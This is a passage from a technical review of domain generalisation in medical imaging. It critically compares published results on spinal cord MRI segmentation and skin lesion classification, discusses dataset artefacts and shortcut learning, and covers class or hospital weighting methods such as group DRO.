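Yao, Hu and Li (2022), in *Enhancing Pseudo Label Quality for Semi-Supervised Domain-Generalized Medical Image Segmentation*, reached a Dice score of 0.79 at Zurich with only 20% of the labels from the other three sites. Their method is semi-supervised, meaning it also learns from unlabelled scans. These came from the same three sites, so this is still a test of domain generalisation.

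The first part of the method changes the style of an image while leaving the anatomy in place. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. Suppose that the brightness along a row of pixels is

100 + 20 cos(x − 1)

The amplitudes are 100 and 20, and the phase of 1 determines where the bright bands fall. If a scan from another hospital has amplitudes of 60 and 5, swapping them in gives

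60 + 5 cos(x − 1)

The row is now darker and has less contrast, but the bands are in the same places, so an outline drawn on the original would still fit. Yao and colleagues take the new amplitudes from a randomly chosen training image and exchange only those of the broadest waves, which carry overall brightness and contrast. For the spinal cord, they give the other image's amplitudes a weight of 0.8. (Their printed formula would also cut the amplitudes of the finer waves to a fifth, which is probably a slip, since the text describes exchanging only the central, low-frequency region.)

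The second part trains two networks of the same design but with different starting weights:

1. Each network outlines both the original image and the restyled one.
2. The average of its two predictions, with every pixel assigned to the likelier class, becomes a *pseudo-label*, a provisional outline that takes the place of an expert's.
3. Each network learns from the other's pseudo-label.
4. If a network's two predictions disagree, its pseudo-label counts for less.

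The disagreement V is the KL divergence between the two predictions, and the loss for each pseudo-label is

e^(−V) × cross-entropy + V

A pseudo-label counts fully when V = 0, and its weight falls to 0.37 when V = 1. The final + V penalises disagreement among each network's predictions. Without it, a network could reduce the cross-entropy term by making V large. On images with expert outlines, both networks learn from those outlines in the usual way. The final outline comes from the average of the two networks' predictions.

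Predictions can agree and still be wrong. If both networks label the same white matter as grey matter in the original and restyled images, V is small and each network reinforces the other's mistake. The restyling can also imitate only hospitals in the training set. It could give a London scan the contrast of a Vanderbilt scan, but it could not reproduce the style of Zurich scans if Zurich was left out of training.

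The method scored 0.871 at London, 0.873 at Montreal, 0.788 at Zurich and 0.917 at Vanderbilt, averaging 0.862. The best earlier semi-supervised method in the paper averaged 0.796 and scored 0.619 at Zurich.

Fourier mixing and the weighting of pseudo-labels may explain little of this lead. Liu and colleagues note that Yao's networks use a pretrained ResNet, whereas the methods in their own comparison use a U-Net without pretraining. Yao and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately only on heart scans. With 2% of the labels and one scanner manufacturer held out, pretrained networks that simply exchanged pseudo-labels scored 0.805, compared with 0.660 for the best earlier method. Adding Fourier mixing raised the score to 0.815, and adding the weighting raised it to 0.826. If the spinal cord results follow the same pattern, most of the improvement comes from the pretrained networks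 and the exchange of pseudo-labels. Yao and colleagues also scaled their training images at random, which might help with Zurich's smaller pixels.

### Progress without a pretrained network

Liu and colleagues propose vMFNet, which shows how well a U-Net can perform without pretraining. It learns 12 recurring patterns in the network's features and describes each point of a scan by how closely the features there match each pattern. One small network turns these match scores into an outline. Another uses the matched patterns to rebuild the original image, so vMFNet can also learn from unlabelled scans.

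vMFNet's average rose from 0.811 with 20% of the labels to 0.840 with all of them, and its score at Zurich rose from 0.667 to 0.707. With 20% of the labels, it matched Yao's method at London (0.881 against 0.871), so Yao's method is better mainly at Montreal and Zurich, the two sites where pooled training did worst.

Scores from different research groups are not always comparable, but those for LDDG are close. It averages 0.788 in Li's experiments and 0.793 in those that Liu and colleagues report, and the two sets differ by at most about 0.01 at any site. On that basis, the 0.796 that Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 is well below what vMFNet achieved two years earlier, although vMFNet also used extra unlabelled scans. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with vMFNet or Yao's method.

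Ordinary training is less reproducible. Liu and colleagues list a score of 0.719 at Vanderbilt for nnU-Net, a U-Net that configures itself to the dataset, with all the labels. Li's pooled U-Net scored 0.878 there. This gap of 0.16 between two versions of the baseline is larger than any method's gain at any site in the first table of scores, so a new method can look impressive simply because its baseline is weak.

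### Few volunteers, all of them healthy

Each site has only ten labelled scans. At Zurich, the scores of Yao's method had a standard deviation of 0.094. If this is the spread over ten volunteers, the 95% margin of error of the mean is about ±0.06. Comparing two methods on the same scans can detect smaller differences than that, but the 0.0005 difference between the averages of KDDG and LDDG is far too small to show that either is better. More volunteers at the same four sites would not help much in predicting the result at a fifth.

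Researchers have also reused these scans for years. Even if nobody tunes a method on the held-out site, researchers know that Zurich is the site where models fail, and a method that does badly there is less likely to be published. Over time, published methods may come to suit these four sites better than they suit hospitals in general.

None of the leave-one-out studies reports the error in grey matter area, the quantity that correlates with disability. If a model overestimates the area by 20% on one scanner and 5% on another, a patient who changes hospitals could seem to have lost or gained tissue. The volunteers were also healthy, with mean ages between 28 and 44 at the four sites, so the scores do not show how well a model works on patients with shrunken grey matter or multiple sclerosis scars. Perone and colleagues left tests on patients to later work. Their network did not work at all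 on scans from phase-sensitive inversion recovery, an MRI method with very different contrast.

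## Skin lesion classification with one dataset left out

Public collections of skin images differ in content much more than collections of spinal cord scans do, since every spinal cord contains grey matter. Some skin collections cover seven kinds of lesion, while others cover only moles and melanomas. A model's accuracy on a new collection therefore depends on the mix of diagnoses as well as on the camera.

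Li and colleagues ran a leave-one-domain-out test on seven collections of skin lesion images, using a protocol from Yoon, Hamarneh and Garbi (2019), *Generalizable Feature Learning in the Presence of Data Bias*. A pretrained ResNet assigns each image to one of seven classes: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer), actinic keratosis (sun damage that can turn into cancer), mole, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma (a harmless firm nodule) or vascular lesion. HAM10000 is always among the training collections, and each of the other six is held out for testing once.

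### What the collections contain

| Collection | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 10,015 | All seven classes, mainly from Vienna and Queensland |
| SONIC | 9,251 | Harmless moles in children |
| MSK | 3,551 | Moles, melanomas and other lesions, nearly all biopsied |
| Derm7pt | 1,926 | Several classes, from a teaching atlas |
| Dermofit | 1,212 | All seven classes, 27% moles |
| UDA | 601 | Probably mostly biopsied moles and melanomas |
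| PH2 | 200 | 160 moles and 40 melanomas |

The image counts come from Chen and colleagues. HAM10000, SONIC, MSK and UDA belong to the ISIC Archive, the public repository of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. One of the archive's collections, described as "Moles in children", has exactly as many images as SONIC. All of these moles are benign, based on a doctor's assessment, a lack of change over time, or both. A model that labels every image a mole therefore scores 100% on SONIC, so accuracy on this dataset measures only how rarely a model gives a false positive.

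MSK is a mixture of five sets. According to the ISIC Archive, the images in one were not taken with modern digital cameras, and another has over 500 melanomas. The archive now lists 9,185 MSK images, far more than the benchmark uses, so these descriptions are only a rough guide to the benchmark's class mix.

Most of the images are dermoscopic, but two collections include ordinary photographs. Dermofit, from the University of Edinburgh, consists entirely of ordinary close-ups. The full library has 1,300 images, but 88 show squamous cell carcinoma, which is not one of the seven classes. The remaining 1,212 include 331 images of moles. Derm7pt has both kinds of image, as *DERM12345* mentions. Its atlas contains only about 1,000 dermoscopic images, so roughly half of the 1,926 in the benchmark are presumably ordinary photographs.

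### Accuracy on each collection

The table gives accuracy on each dataset when that dataset was left out of training. The first five rows are from Li and colleagues and the last three from Chen and colleagues.

| Method | Dermofit | Derm7pt | MSK | PH2 | SONIC | UDA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.249 | 0.568 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.861 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Contrastive alignment | 0.276 | 0.574 | 0.683 | 0.750 | 0.905 | 0.676 | 0.644 |
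| MLDG | 0.267 | 0.566 | 0.689 | 0.802 | 0.882 | 0.632 | 0.640 |
| MASF | 0.269 | 0.568 | 0.682 | 0.783 | 0.920 | 0.654 | 0.646 |
| LDDG | 0.279 | 0.601 | 0.697 | 0.817 | 0.927 | 0.698 | 0.670 |
| KDDG (distillation) | 0.319 | 0.583 | 0.701 | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.688 | 0.689 |
| SWAD (weight averaging) | 0.358 | 0.549 | 0.684 | 0.917 | 0.982 | 0.724 | 0.702 |
| Chen's small-data method | 0.378 | 0.612 | 0.728 | 0.942 | 0.989 | 0.749 | 0.733 |

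Li and colleagues suggest that the differences between targets reflect how different each collection is from the sources. The class mix matters at least as much. A model that labelled every image "mole" would score 0.273 on Dermofit, 0.800 on PH2 and 1.000 on SONIC. Pooled training scores no higher than this on any of the three.

Pooled training may still have taught the models something, because models with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. Li and colleagues reserve 30% of each collection for testing and keep the class proportions, which gives PH2 a test set of 48 moles and 12 melanomas. A model that recognises every mole but finds no melanoma gets 48 of the 60 images right, and would be dangerous in a clinic. A model that finds all 12 melanomas but mislabels 12 moles gets the same score, and would cause some unnecessary biopsies. Neither paper reports melanoma sensitivity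 for these tests, so readers cannot tell which kind of mistake the models made.

Very high accuracy limits how many melanomas a model can have missed. Chen's method misclassifies 3.5 of the 60 PH2 images on average. Even if every error were a missed melanoma, it would still find an average of 8.5 of the 12, or 71%. LDDG makes 11 errors, so it could have found as few as one of the 12.

PH2's 60 test images are also too few to separate methods with similar accuracy. One image changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, which is LDDG's entire lead over pooled training there. At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error for 60 images is about 10 points. The spread over repeated runs is much smaller, at 1.7 points for pooled training, but it does not measure how much the result would vary with other patients. In the overall average, these 60 images count as much as the roughly 2,800 test images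 from SONIC.

### Weight averaging again

Chen and colleagues state that every method they compare with uses weight averaging. The spinal cord scores cast doubt on this, and the skin scores contradict it for pooled training. SWAD is their name for pooled training with weight averaging, so the pooled training and SWAD rows should be identical, but their averages are 0.629 and 0.702. The rows for pooled training and MASF match Li's 2020 results to the fourth decimal place, including the spreads, and LDDG's mean scores also match.

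Wang and colleagues did not test KDDG on skin images, so its scores must come from a newer run, which may have included weight averaging.

Tian and colleagues repeated pooled training in 2021 and it averaged 0.633, so the low baseline was not just an unlucky run. When they added BigAug, the random image changes that helped with the Zurich spinal cord scans, the average fell slightly, to 0.622, possibly because BigAug alters colour and sharpness that help identify a lesion.

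SWAD therefore seems to be a real improvement over pooled training, although averaging may not explain all of the gain. Chen and colleagues drew 32 images from every source collection at each training step, which gives a small collection as much influence as a large one. In addition, more than half of the average gain comes from PH2 and SONIC, where most or all lesions are moles.

The small-data method's lead over SWAD, 0.733 against 0.702, is the best estimate of what the method adds. It is ahead on all six targets, and more than half of its lead comes from Derm7pt and MSK, which cover more diagnoses. This is better evidence than the result of the spinal cord test, where the lead was only 0.011.

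LDDG's advantage over pooled training also comes from a fair comparison, because neither used weight averaging in 2020. Those figures don't show whether LDDG would still help when added to SWAD. Li and colleagues also tested LDDG's two components separately with UDA held out. Their scores are consistent with a test set of 182 images, of which pooled training classified 114 correctly, the Gaussian penalty alone 122, the rank penalty alone 124, and both together 127. Adding the Gaussian penalty to the rank penalty therefore resulted in three more correct classifications.

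### Training on HAM10000 alone

The task is harder when a model is trained on a single collection. When Li and colleagues trained only on HAM10000, average accuracy on the other six collections fell to 0.409 with ordinary training and 0.523 with LDDG. On SONIC, accuracy with ordinary training was 0.503, so the model misdiagnosed about half of the children's harmless moles.

Two of the scores for ordinary training look wrong. Its PH2 score is 0.4945, which would be 29.7 correct images out of 60. This is identical to its UDA score, so it may be a copying error. Its MSK score is 0.167, whereas Bayasi, Hamarneh and Garbi (2022), in *BoosterNet*, report 0.489 for the same type of network trained on the same collection. They balanced the classes and Li and colleagues did not, but the gap is large enough to suggest a failed run or another error. The gap accounts for half of LDDG's average lead.

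Bayasi and colleagues also tested LDDG themselves:

| Training on HAM10000 | HAM10000 | Dermofit | Derm7pt | MSK | UDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8% | 30.9% | 39.7% | 48.9% | 59.3% |
| LDDG | 75.2% | 29.3% | 52.5% | 48.9% | 57.0% |
| BoosterNet | 85.5% | 72.6% | 62.5% | 68.4% | 79.6% |

LDDG helped only on Derm7pt, and it lost 8.5 points on HAM10000 itself. This does not contradict Li's main result, because LDDG is meant to find what several sources have in common, and here it had only one source.

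BoosterNet, a small network that reuses selected features from an already trained network, did far better on every target collection. However, Bayasi and colleagues chose two of its settings using labelled validation images from those collections, so this was not a strict test of domain generalisation. Choosing two settings this way is unlikely to explain a 42-point gain on Dermofit, but a gain that large is a good reason for another group to repeat the experiment.

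### Why Dermofit is so difficult

Dermofit's unusual class mix is one reason models do badly on it. When Li and colleagues added five more collections to HAM10000, accuracy with ordinary training rose on every target except Dermofit, where it fell from 0.300 to 0.249. Several of the added collections consist mostly or entirely of moles. A model biased toward predicting moles will do badly on Dermofit, where 73% of the lesions are something else.

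Class mix explains at most part of the drop in accuracy, because Bayasi and colleagues balanced the classes and accuracy still fell from 84% on HAM10000 to 31% on Dermofit. The main remaining cause is probably the camera. Dermofit and Derm7pt, the two collections with ordinary photographs, also have the lowest scores. A photograph taken without the magnifier shows less of the structure below the skin's surface, and reflections can hide some of the rest.

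Bayasi and colleagues also measured the distance between each collection's features and those of the HAM10000 training images. It was 0.99 for Dermofit, 0.89 for Derm7pt, 0.63 for MSK and 0.62 for UDA, compared with 0.01 for other images from HAM10000. Accuracy with ordinary training fell as the distance grew. However, there were only four collections, and a different mix of diagnoses would also change the features.

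Incompatible labels seem less likely to be the main problem. BoosterNet, trained on HAM10000, reportedly agrees with Dermofit's experts on 73% of the images, which no model could do if those experts used the class names very differently. Training a network on half of Dermofit and testing it on the rest would show how accurate a model can be on these photographs and labels, but neither Li nor Bayasi reports this test.

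MILK10k, which the ISIC Archive published in 2025, contains a close-up photograph and a dermoscopic image of each of 5,240 lesions. Biopsy or surgery confirmed 95.7% of the diagnoses. Giving a model both images of a lesion tests the effect of the imaging method, because the patient, diagnosis and labelling stay the same.

### Duplicate images

Leaving a dataset out doesn't test a model on new images if copies of those images remain in the training data. Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, found many duplicates within and between the archive's yearly challenge sets, including some that appeared in both training and test data.

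The archive now lists HAM10000, for example, with 11,720 images instead of 10,015. The difference equals the number of validation and test images in one task of the 2018 challenge (193 + 1,512). A developer who trained on the larger version and tested on that challenge would apparently be testing on training images.

The risk is probably smaller in the seven-collection test because most of the collections come from different clinics. However, Li and Chen do not mention checking for duplicates, which would take little work compared with training the models.

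### Rulers, ink and coloured patches

Slides from the ISIC Workshop (2022) distinguish three problems that a single accuracy figure combines. The first is a change in the type of image, such as from dermoscopy to ordinary photographs. The second is an *artefact*, an object or mark in the image that happens to occur with a diagnosis. The third is a group of patients, such as people with dark skin, who are rare in the training data.

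Artefacts can make a model look accurate for the wrong reason. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) lists colour charts, ruler marks and hair as possible examples. Slides from the ISIC Workshop (2019) report that networks that received only the skin around the lesion, or an image with a box covering the lesion, did better than networks that received maps of the features dermatologists look for. The surroundings evidently carry information about the diagnosis, much of which may be missing from another clinic's images.

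Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, measured the effect of one artefact. Of 19,298 benign images from the ISIC Archive, 46% showed a coloured patch beside the lesion. None of the 2,506 malignant images did. They trained a standard network on 80% of the images and then edited the test images:

| Test images | Measure | Before editing | After editing |
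|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, patch added | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.191 |
| Benign, patch removed | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.788 |

Adding a patch made the network miss most of the cancers it had previously found. Filling the same areas with artificial skin had little effect, so the patches did not simply cover something important.

The patches also made the network's overall specificity misleading. It was 0.750 on the full test set, but 0.999 on benign images with patches and 0.537 on those without. A clinic that does not use patches would get a specificity of about 0.54, even if its patients and camera were the same. The shortcut does not explain all of the difference, since the images with patches also seem to be easier cases.

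Nauta and colleagues then replaced the patches in the training images with artificial skin and retrained the network. Removing patches from benign test images now had little effect, but adding them to malignant ones still lowered sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. Because the new training images contained no patches, the network could not have learned from them to associate patches with benign lesions. Its errors may instead be a reaction to an unfamiliar object. Removing the object behind a shortcut from the training data therefore does not guarantee that a model will correctly classify images containing that object.

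All 8,973 images with patches are benign, and their number is close to the size of SONIC, so most may well be SONIC images. If they are, a network trained with SONIC among its source collections can recognise many of SONIC's moles from the patch and learn little about moles that would help elsewhere.

Other artefacts are harder to remove because they are related to the lesion itself. Dark corners appear when the round view of a dermatoscope does not fill the frame. Pewton, Cassidy and Kendrick (2024) labelled 10,250 images to study this effect. They explain that a doctor can usually zoom in to remove the dark corners, but not if the lesion is too large to fit. A dark corner can therefore be a sign of a large lesion. According to Nauta and colleagues, rulers are more common beside malignant lesions.

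Researchers have tried to make networks ignore such cues. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) examined seven kinds of artefact and concluded that the available methods were not yet ready to solve the problem. *Skin Deep Unlearning* applies similar methods to ink marks, rulers and traces of the imaging instrument. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* groups the training images by artefact instead of by hospital, so that methods designed for several hospitals can find what images with and without rulers have in common. The paper also grades its training and test sets by how strongly artefacts correlate with diagnoses, which shows more clearly than a single average score how quickly a model fails as a shortcut disappears.

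All of this requires labels for the artefacts. MILK10k includes automatic labels for hair, gel, pen marks and other things, produced with MONET, a model pretrained on dermatology images and text. These labels are probabilities and will contain errors, but a developer can use them to compare accuracy with and without pen marks on thousands of lesions.

### Darker skin

Poor results on darker skin are easily confused with the effect of a new camera, because collections with more varied patients often use different equipment. PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of 2,298 smartphone images, records patients' skin type. It also differs from most ISIC collections in its cameras, patients and labels. Biopsies confirmed all of its cancers but only about 58% of all its diagnoses. A model's low score on the collection as a whole could be due to any of these differences.

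Comparing skin types within one clinic avoids much of this confusion. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York recruited 64 patients spread evenly over the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which range from very fair to very dark, and published 4,879 dermoscopic images in 2024. All the lesions are assumed to be benign, so the images can show whether a model raises more false alarms on dark skin but not whether it misses more melanomas. With about 11 patients per skin type, even the false alarm rates will be uncertain, however many images each patient contributes.

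Another approach is to keep the test images fixed and change only the patients in the training set. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) trains models on ISIC images with different proportions of men and women, or of younger and older patients, and tests them all on the smartphone pictures in PAD-UFES-20 and on Derm7pt. Because every model is tested on the same images, the camera alone cannot explain why one does better than another.

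The same design would work for skin tone if there were enough melanomas on dark skin to vary their share of the training set. According to *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, these are so rare that collecting a balanced set could take many years. The paper instead trains networks to discard information about skin tone. This could stop a network from using skin tone as a shortcut, but it cannot teach the network what melanoma looks like on dark skin if the training set contains very few examples.

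## Experiments on small and unbalanced training sets

Melanoma on dark skin is an extreme case of a common problem. When a disease is rare, developers have few training images of it, the images often come from only a few hospitals, and some hospitals or diagnoses supply far more images than others. These conditions usually occur together, so a poor result at a new hospital does not show which one caused it. Some experiments vary one condition and hold the others roughly constant.

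### Few images

A network has enough adjustable weights to memorise a small training set, including details of individual patients that don't help it interpret other patients' images. A small set also covers less of the natural variation in anatomy and disease, so more of a new hospital's images fall outside the range it covers.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of images in the skin lesion test, with MSK as the held-out collection. They trained on a random share of the images from each source collection and measured accuracy on MSK:

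| Share of images kept | BDIL | DNA | Chen's small-data method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.706 ± 0.028 | 0.712 ± 0.014 | 0.728 ± 0.012 |
| 80% | 0.663 ± 0.092 | 0.659 ± 0.002 | 0.698 ± 0.004 |
| 60% | 0.647 ± 0.011 | 0.615 ± 0.011 | 0.664 ± 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.649 ± 0.017 | 0.607 ± 0.011 | 0.658 ± 0.006 |

BDIL is an earlier method that also uses Bayesian layers, and DNA is a non-Bayesian method. Chen and colleagues could not reduce the training data below 40% because each training step draws 32 images from every source, and PH2 would have had too few.

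The small-data method's lead over DNA grows from 0.016 to 0.051 as images become scarcer, but its lead over BDIL shrinks from 0.022 to 0.009. This suggests that the Bayesian layers matter more here than the new alignment losses. The table does not include pooled training, but pooled training with weight averaging scored 0.684 on MSK using all the images. The small-data method scores higher than that with 80% of the images and lower with 60%.

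In a harsher version, Chen and colleagues trained the models on only 20, 30 or 40 images of each class from each source. With 20, accuracy was 0.604 for the small-data method, 0.557 for BDIL and 0.505 for DNA. That setting has at most 840 training images across the six sources and seven classes, compared with about 4,600 in the 40% version, yet the small-data method's accuracy was only 0.054 lower. But the mix of diagnoses also changed, which can itself raise or lower accuracy.

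Having few training images seems to reduce accuracy more on new scanners than on the training scanner. In *The Impact of Domain Shift on Left and Right Ventricle Segmentation*, Ugurlu, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2021) trained networks to outline the heart's ventricles on MRI scans of 30, 60, 120 or 240 patients. When the training set was small, adding patients improved the Dice score more on other scanners than on the training scanner, but the gains on other scanners also slowed sooner. For one pair of scanners, the score fell when the training set grew beyond 120 patients. *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net* (2026) likewise reports little practical benefit beyond a few hundred cases and suggests that 400 to 500 varied cases can be enough for old strokes.

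### Few hospitals

Training images from a single hospital don't show how images differ between hospitals. If grey matter has the same brightness in every training scan, a model can learn to rely on brightness to identify it, and adding scans from the same machine reinforces this. Researchers test the effect of variety by keeping the number of training images fixed and drawing them from more hospitals.

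The largest such experiment is in *Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation* (2022). Four networks each learned from 1,049 scans from a single site, and others learned from 1,049 scans from about 70 datasets. The single-site networks did significantly worse at the other three sites than on new scans from their own site (p < 0.00001). The networks trained on many datasets showed no significant difference between sites included in their training data and new sites (p = 0.11). At new sites, they scored almost as high as the single-site networks did at their own sites. One program, FreeSurfer, drew nearly all the reference outlines, so differences in how sites label scans cannot explain the result.

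In the same study, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar sites narrowed steadily as the number of datasets rose from 1 to 70. It is unclear whether variety alone caused this. The main text gives a constant total of 1,049 scans, but the graph's caption gives 15 scans per dataset, which would mean the training set also grew.

Training on more than one scanner can help even with only 30 patients. Ugurlu and colleagues trained networks on patients with diseased heart muscle, taking all 30 from one scanner, all 30 from another, or 15 from each. On a third scanner, the published Dice scores for three groups of patients average 0.874 and 0.763 for the single-scanner networks and 0.885 for the mixed one. Mixing was only slightly better than using the better scanner, but a developer would not know in advance which scanner that was.

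*Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) reports a smaller effect. It compares models that trace bundles of nerve fibres, trained on either 20 people from one site or 20 people from six sites. The six-site model had a higher Dice score at the five added sites (0.649 against 0.631), but its advantage was almost as large at the original site (0.637 against 0.620). In this experiment, training on more sites improved the model generally but had little specific effect on transfer between sites.

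Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2021), in *Domain generalization in deep learning for contrast-enhanced imaging*, trained models on heart scans of 42 to 44 patients from one to four hospitals. Adding hospitals helped when the scans were left unaltered, but not when the researchers randomly changed the scans' size, brightness and sharpness during training. They conclude that such changes can replace data from several hospitals. However, they set the range of sizes using the smallest and largest voxels at all four hospitals, so even the single-hospital model's training used some information from the others.

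In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), a model's outputs for the same tissue agreed better across scanners as its training data covered more scanner types, up to five, but including two similar scanners from one manufacturer made little difference.

### One patient from each of 56 sites

Aslani, Murino and colleagues (2019), in *Scanner Invariant Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation from MRI*, used data from 117 patients across 56 sites, with very few patients at each site. To keep the sites balanced, they used one scan of one patient per site and trained on about 34 patients at a time. Every test patient therefore came from a site absent from the training set.

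They attached a small second network that takes the segmentation network's features and gives each training site a probability. The total loss is

segmentation loss + λ × site penalty

They tried three penalties:

- The *uniform* penalty is lowest when all sites get the same probability. For n sites with probabilities c₁ to c_n, it is −(1/n)(ln c₁ + … + ln c_n). With four sites, it is 1.82 for probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 1.39 when all four are 0.25.
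- The *random* penalty is ordinary cross-entropy, but with the site labels shuffled at every training step.
- The *correlation* penalty is the correlation between the predicted probabilities and the true site.

The mean Dice score was 0.454 without a penalty, 0.464 with the correlation penalty, 0.489 with the uniform penalty and 0.500 with the random penalty. The random penalty also raised the share of lesions found from 43% to 46% without increasing false positives.

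It is doubtful that removing scanner information caused the gain. With one patient per site, recognising the site is the same as recognising the patient, so the penalty may simply have discouraged memorisation. The paper also describes no step in which the second network learns to identify sites. That network could satisfy the uniform penalty by giving equal probabilities for every input, which would leave the scanner information in the features unchanged. A comparison with several patients per site would help separate these explanations.

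### Weighting classes and hospitals

More training data can make a model worse if the sources contribute unequal amounts. In the brain MRI study with 70 datasets, a model trained on almost 3,000 scans scored lower than one trained on a balanced set of 1,049, which the researchers attribute to the imbalance in the larger set. When data are pooled for training, a hospital that supplies 90% of the images largely determines the result.

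*Class weighting* multiplies the loss on each image by a number that is larger for rarer classes. With 950 moles and 50 melanomas, each melanoma might count 19 times as much as a mole, which gives the two classes equal influence. *Resampling* has a similar effect. The developer either shows the model the rare images more often, which makes the model more likely to memorise them, or discards some of the common ones, which wastes data. After weighting or resampling, the developer has to correct the model's scores for the prevalence at the clinic.

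*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) gives more weight to whichever group the model currently handles worst. A group can be a hospital, or a combination such as women with a particular cancer. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g for a model with weights θ, the objective is

minimise over θ: the largest L_g(θ) of any group g

Suppose that three hospitals supply equal numbers of images, and that two models have these losses:

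| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

Switching from pooled training to group DRO changes the preferred model from A to B. In practice, group DRO starts with equal weights for the hospitals. At each training step, it multiplies each hospital's weight by e^(ηL), where L is that hospital's loss and η is a small step size, then rescales the weights to sum to one. With η = 0.01 and model A's losses, the weights after 100 steps are about 0.24, 0.29 and 0.48. The weighted loss is then 0.59 for model A and 0.55 for model B, so minimising it now leads to B.

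Group DRO protects the worst-off hospital in the training set, which helps a new hospital only if the two are alike. The hospital with the highest loss may also be the one with the blurriest images or the least reliable labels, and group DRO would then concentrate on those images or labels.

### A CT classifier trained at four centres

In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained a model with group DRO to detect COVID-19 in chest CT scans. The 1,222 training scans came from four centres. Three centres each supplied 175 scans with COVID-19 and about 165 without, but centre 2 supplied only 39 with COVID-19 and 165 without. To stop group DRO from putting all its weight on one centre, they added a penalty equal to α times the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights.

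The table gives the average of the two classes' F1 scores at each centre. Focal loss, one of the alternatives, reduces the influence of images that the model already classifies confidently.

| Training loss | Centre 0 | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weighting | 0.920 | 0.841 | 0.489 | 0.965 | 0.804 |
| Focal loss | 0.920 | 0.943 | 0.489 | 0.954 | 0.827 |
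| Group DRO, α = 0 | 0.909 | 0.920 | 0.483 | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.1 | 0.943 | 0.909 | 0.477 | 0.965 | 0.824 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.5 | 0.920 | 0.955 | 0.489 | 0.977 | 0.835 |

Centre 2's low score of 0.489 is due to the makeup of its validation set. None of the 45 scans is a COVID-19 case, so the F1 score for that class is zero whatever the model predicts, and the average over the two classes cannot exceed 0.5. A score of 0.489 corresponds to two scans wrongly classified as COVID-19.

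The best version leads focal loss by about three of the 308 validation scans, and class weighting by about 11, nearly all of them at centre 1. Even these differences may be overestimates, because Johnny and colleagues also used the validation scans to decide when to stop training.

The penalty itself should have had no effect if the code follows the published formulas. It depends only on the centres' weights, so it cannot change how the network's parameters are trained, and the rule that updates the weights does not include it. In a second task, the F1 score for women with squamous cell lung cancer, a group with five training scans, was 0.53, 0.33, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.32 as α rose from 0 to 1. These jumps look more like chance than a response to α. All four centres also supplied training scans, so the experiment does not test transfer to a new hospital.

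### A weighted loss that fails at another institution

Class weighting can do harm when the weights suit only the source data. Crisan and Borza (2026), in *Post-Operative Glioma Segmentation via Loss Stabilization, Normalization and Subspace Attention*, trained networks to outline what remains of a brain tumour after surgery. One used the generalised Dice loss, which sets each tissue class's weight automatically from its volume so that large classes do not dominate. The baseline used a Dice loss plus cross-entropy with hand-chosen class weights.

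For the whole lesion, the Dice score of the volume-weighted network fell from 0.88 on patients from the training collection to 0.73 on patients from another institution. The baseline's score fell from 0.91 to 0.84. The Hausdorff distance, excluding the largest 5% of distances, rose from 11 to 36 mm with volume weighting and from 4 to 10 mm with the baseline.

Crisan and Borza suggest that volume weighting fitted the network to the tissue proportions at the training site. They did not test this by changing the proportions, but the gap between the two networks at the new institution did vary by tissue. They scored nearly the same on the tumour core (0.69 and 0.71), while the volume-weighted network did much worse on the abnormal tissue around the tumour (0.72 against 0.82) and on the cavity left by surgery (0.45 against 0.59). Averaging its predictions with those of a stronger network, nnU-Net,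 gave a score of 0.90 on the training collection, against 0.94 for nnU-Net alone.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Adding a hospital to the training set can reduce performance even at that hospital. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks using four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 chest X-rays each. For nine labels, such as pneumonia, they compared a network trained on one collection with one trained on that collection and a second. They tested both networks on both collections and calculated accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients from each. The lowest of these four figures is the *worst-group accuracy*.

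Compton and colleagues found that adding images from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). When they kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%, so part of the usual benefit of adding a second hospital comes from having more images.

Their explanation is the shortcut described earlier, in which a network uses an image's source as a clue to the disease. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in the MIMIC collection and 1.3% of those in the NIH collection. A network could identify which of the four collections an image came from with 73% accuracy using only an 8 × 8 pixel patch from its centre. In 37 of the 47 comparisons, accuracy rose for the patients whom the shortcut classifies correctly (for pneumonia, ill patients from MIMIC and healthy ones from NIH) and fell for the others.

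The operating threshold may also contribute. Adding a collection in which the disease is rare tends to lower all patients' scores, so a model with a fixed threshold misses more patients who have the disease, whether or not it recognises the hospital. The harm tended to be greater when the disease was rarer in the added collection, which fits both explanations. Worst-group accuracy was low to begin with (median 0.16 for pneumonia), and adjusting the threshold might have improved it.

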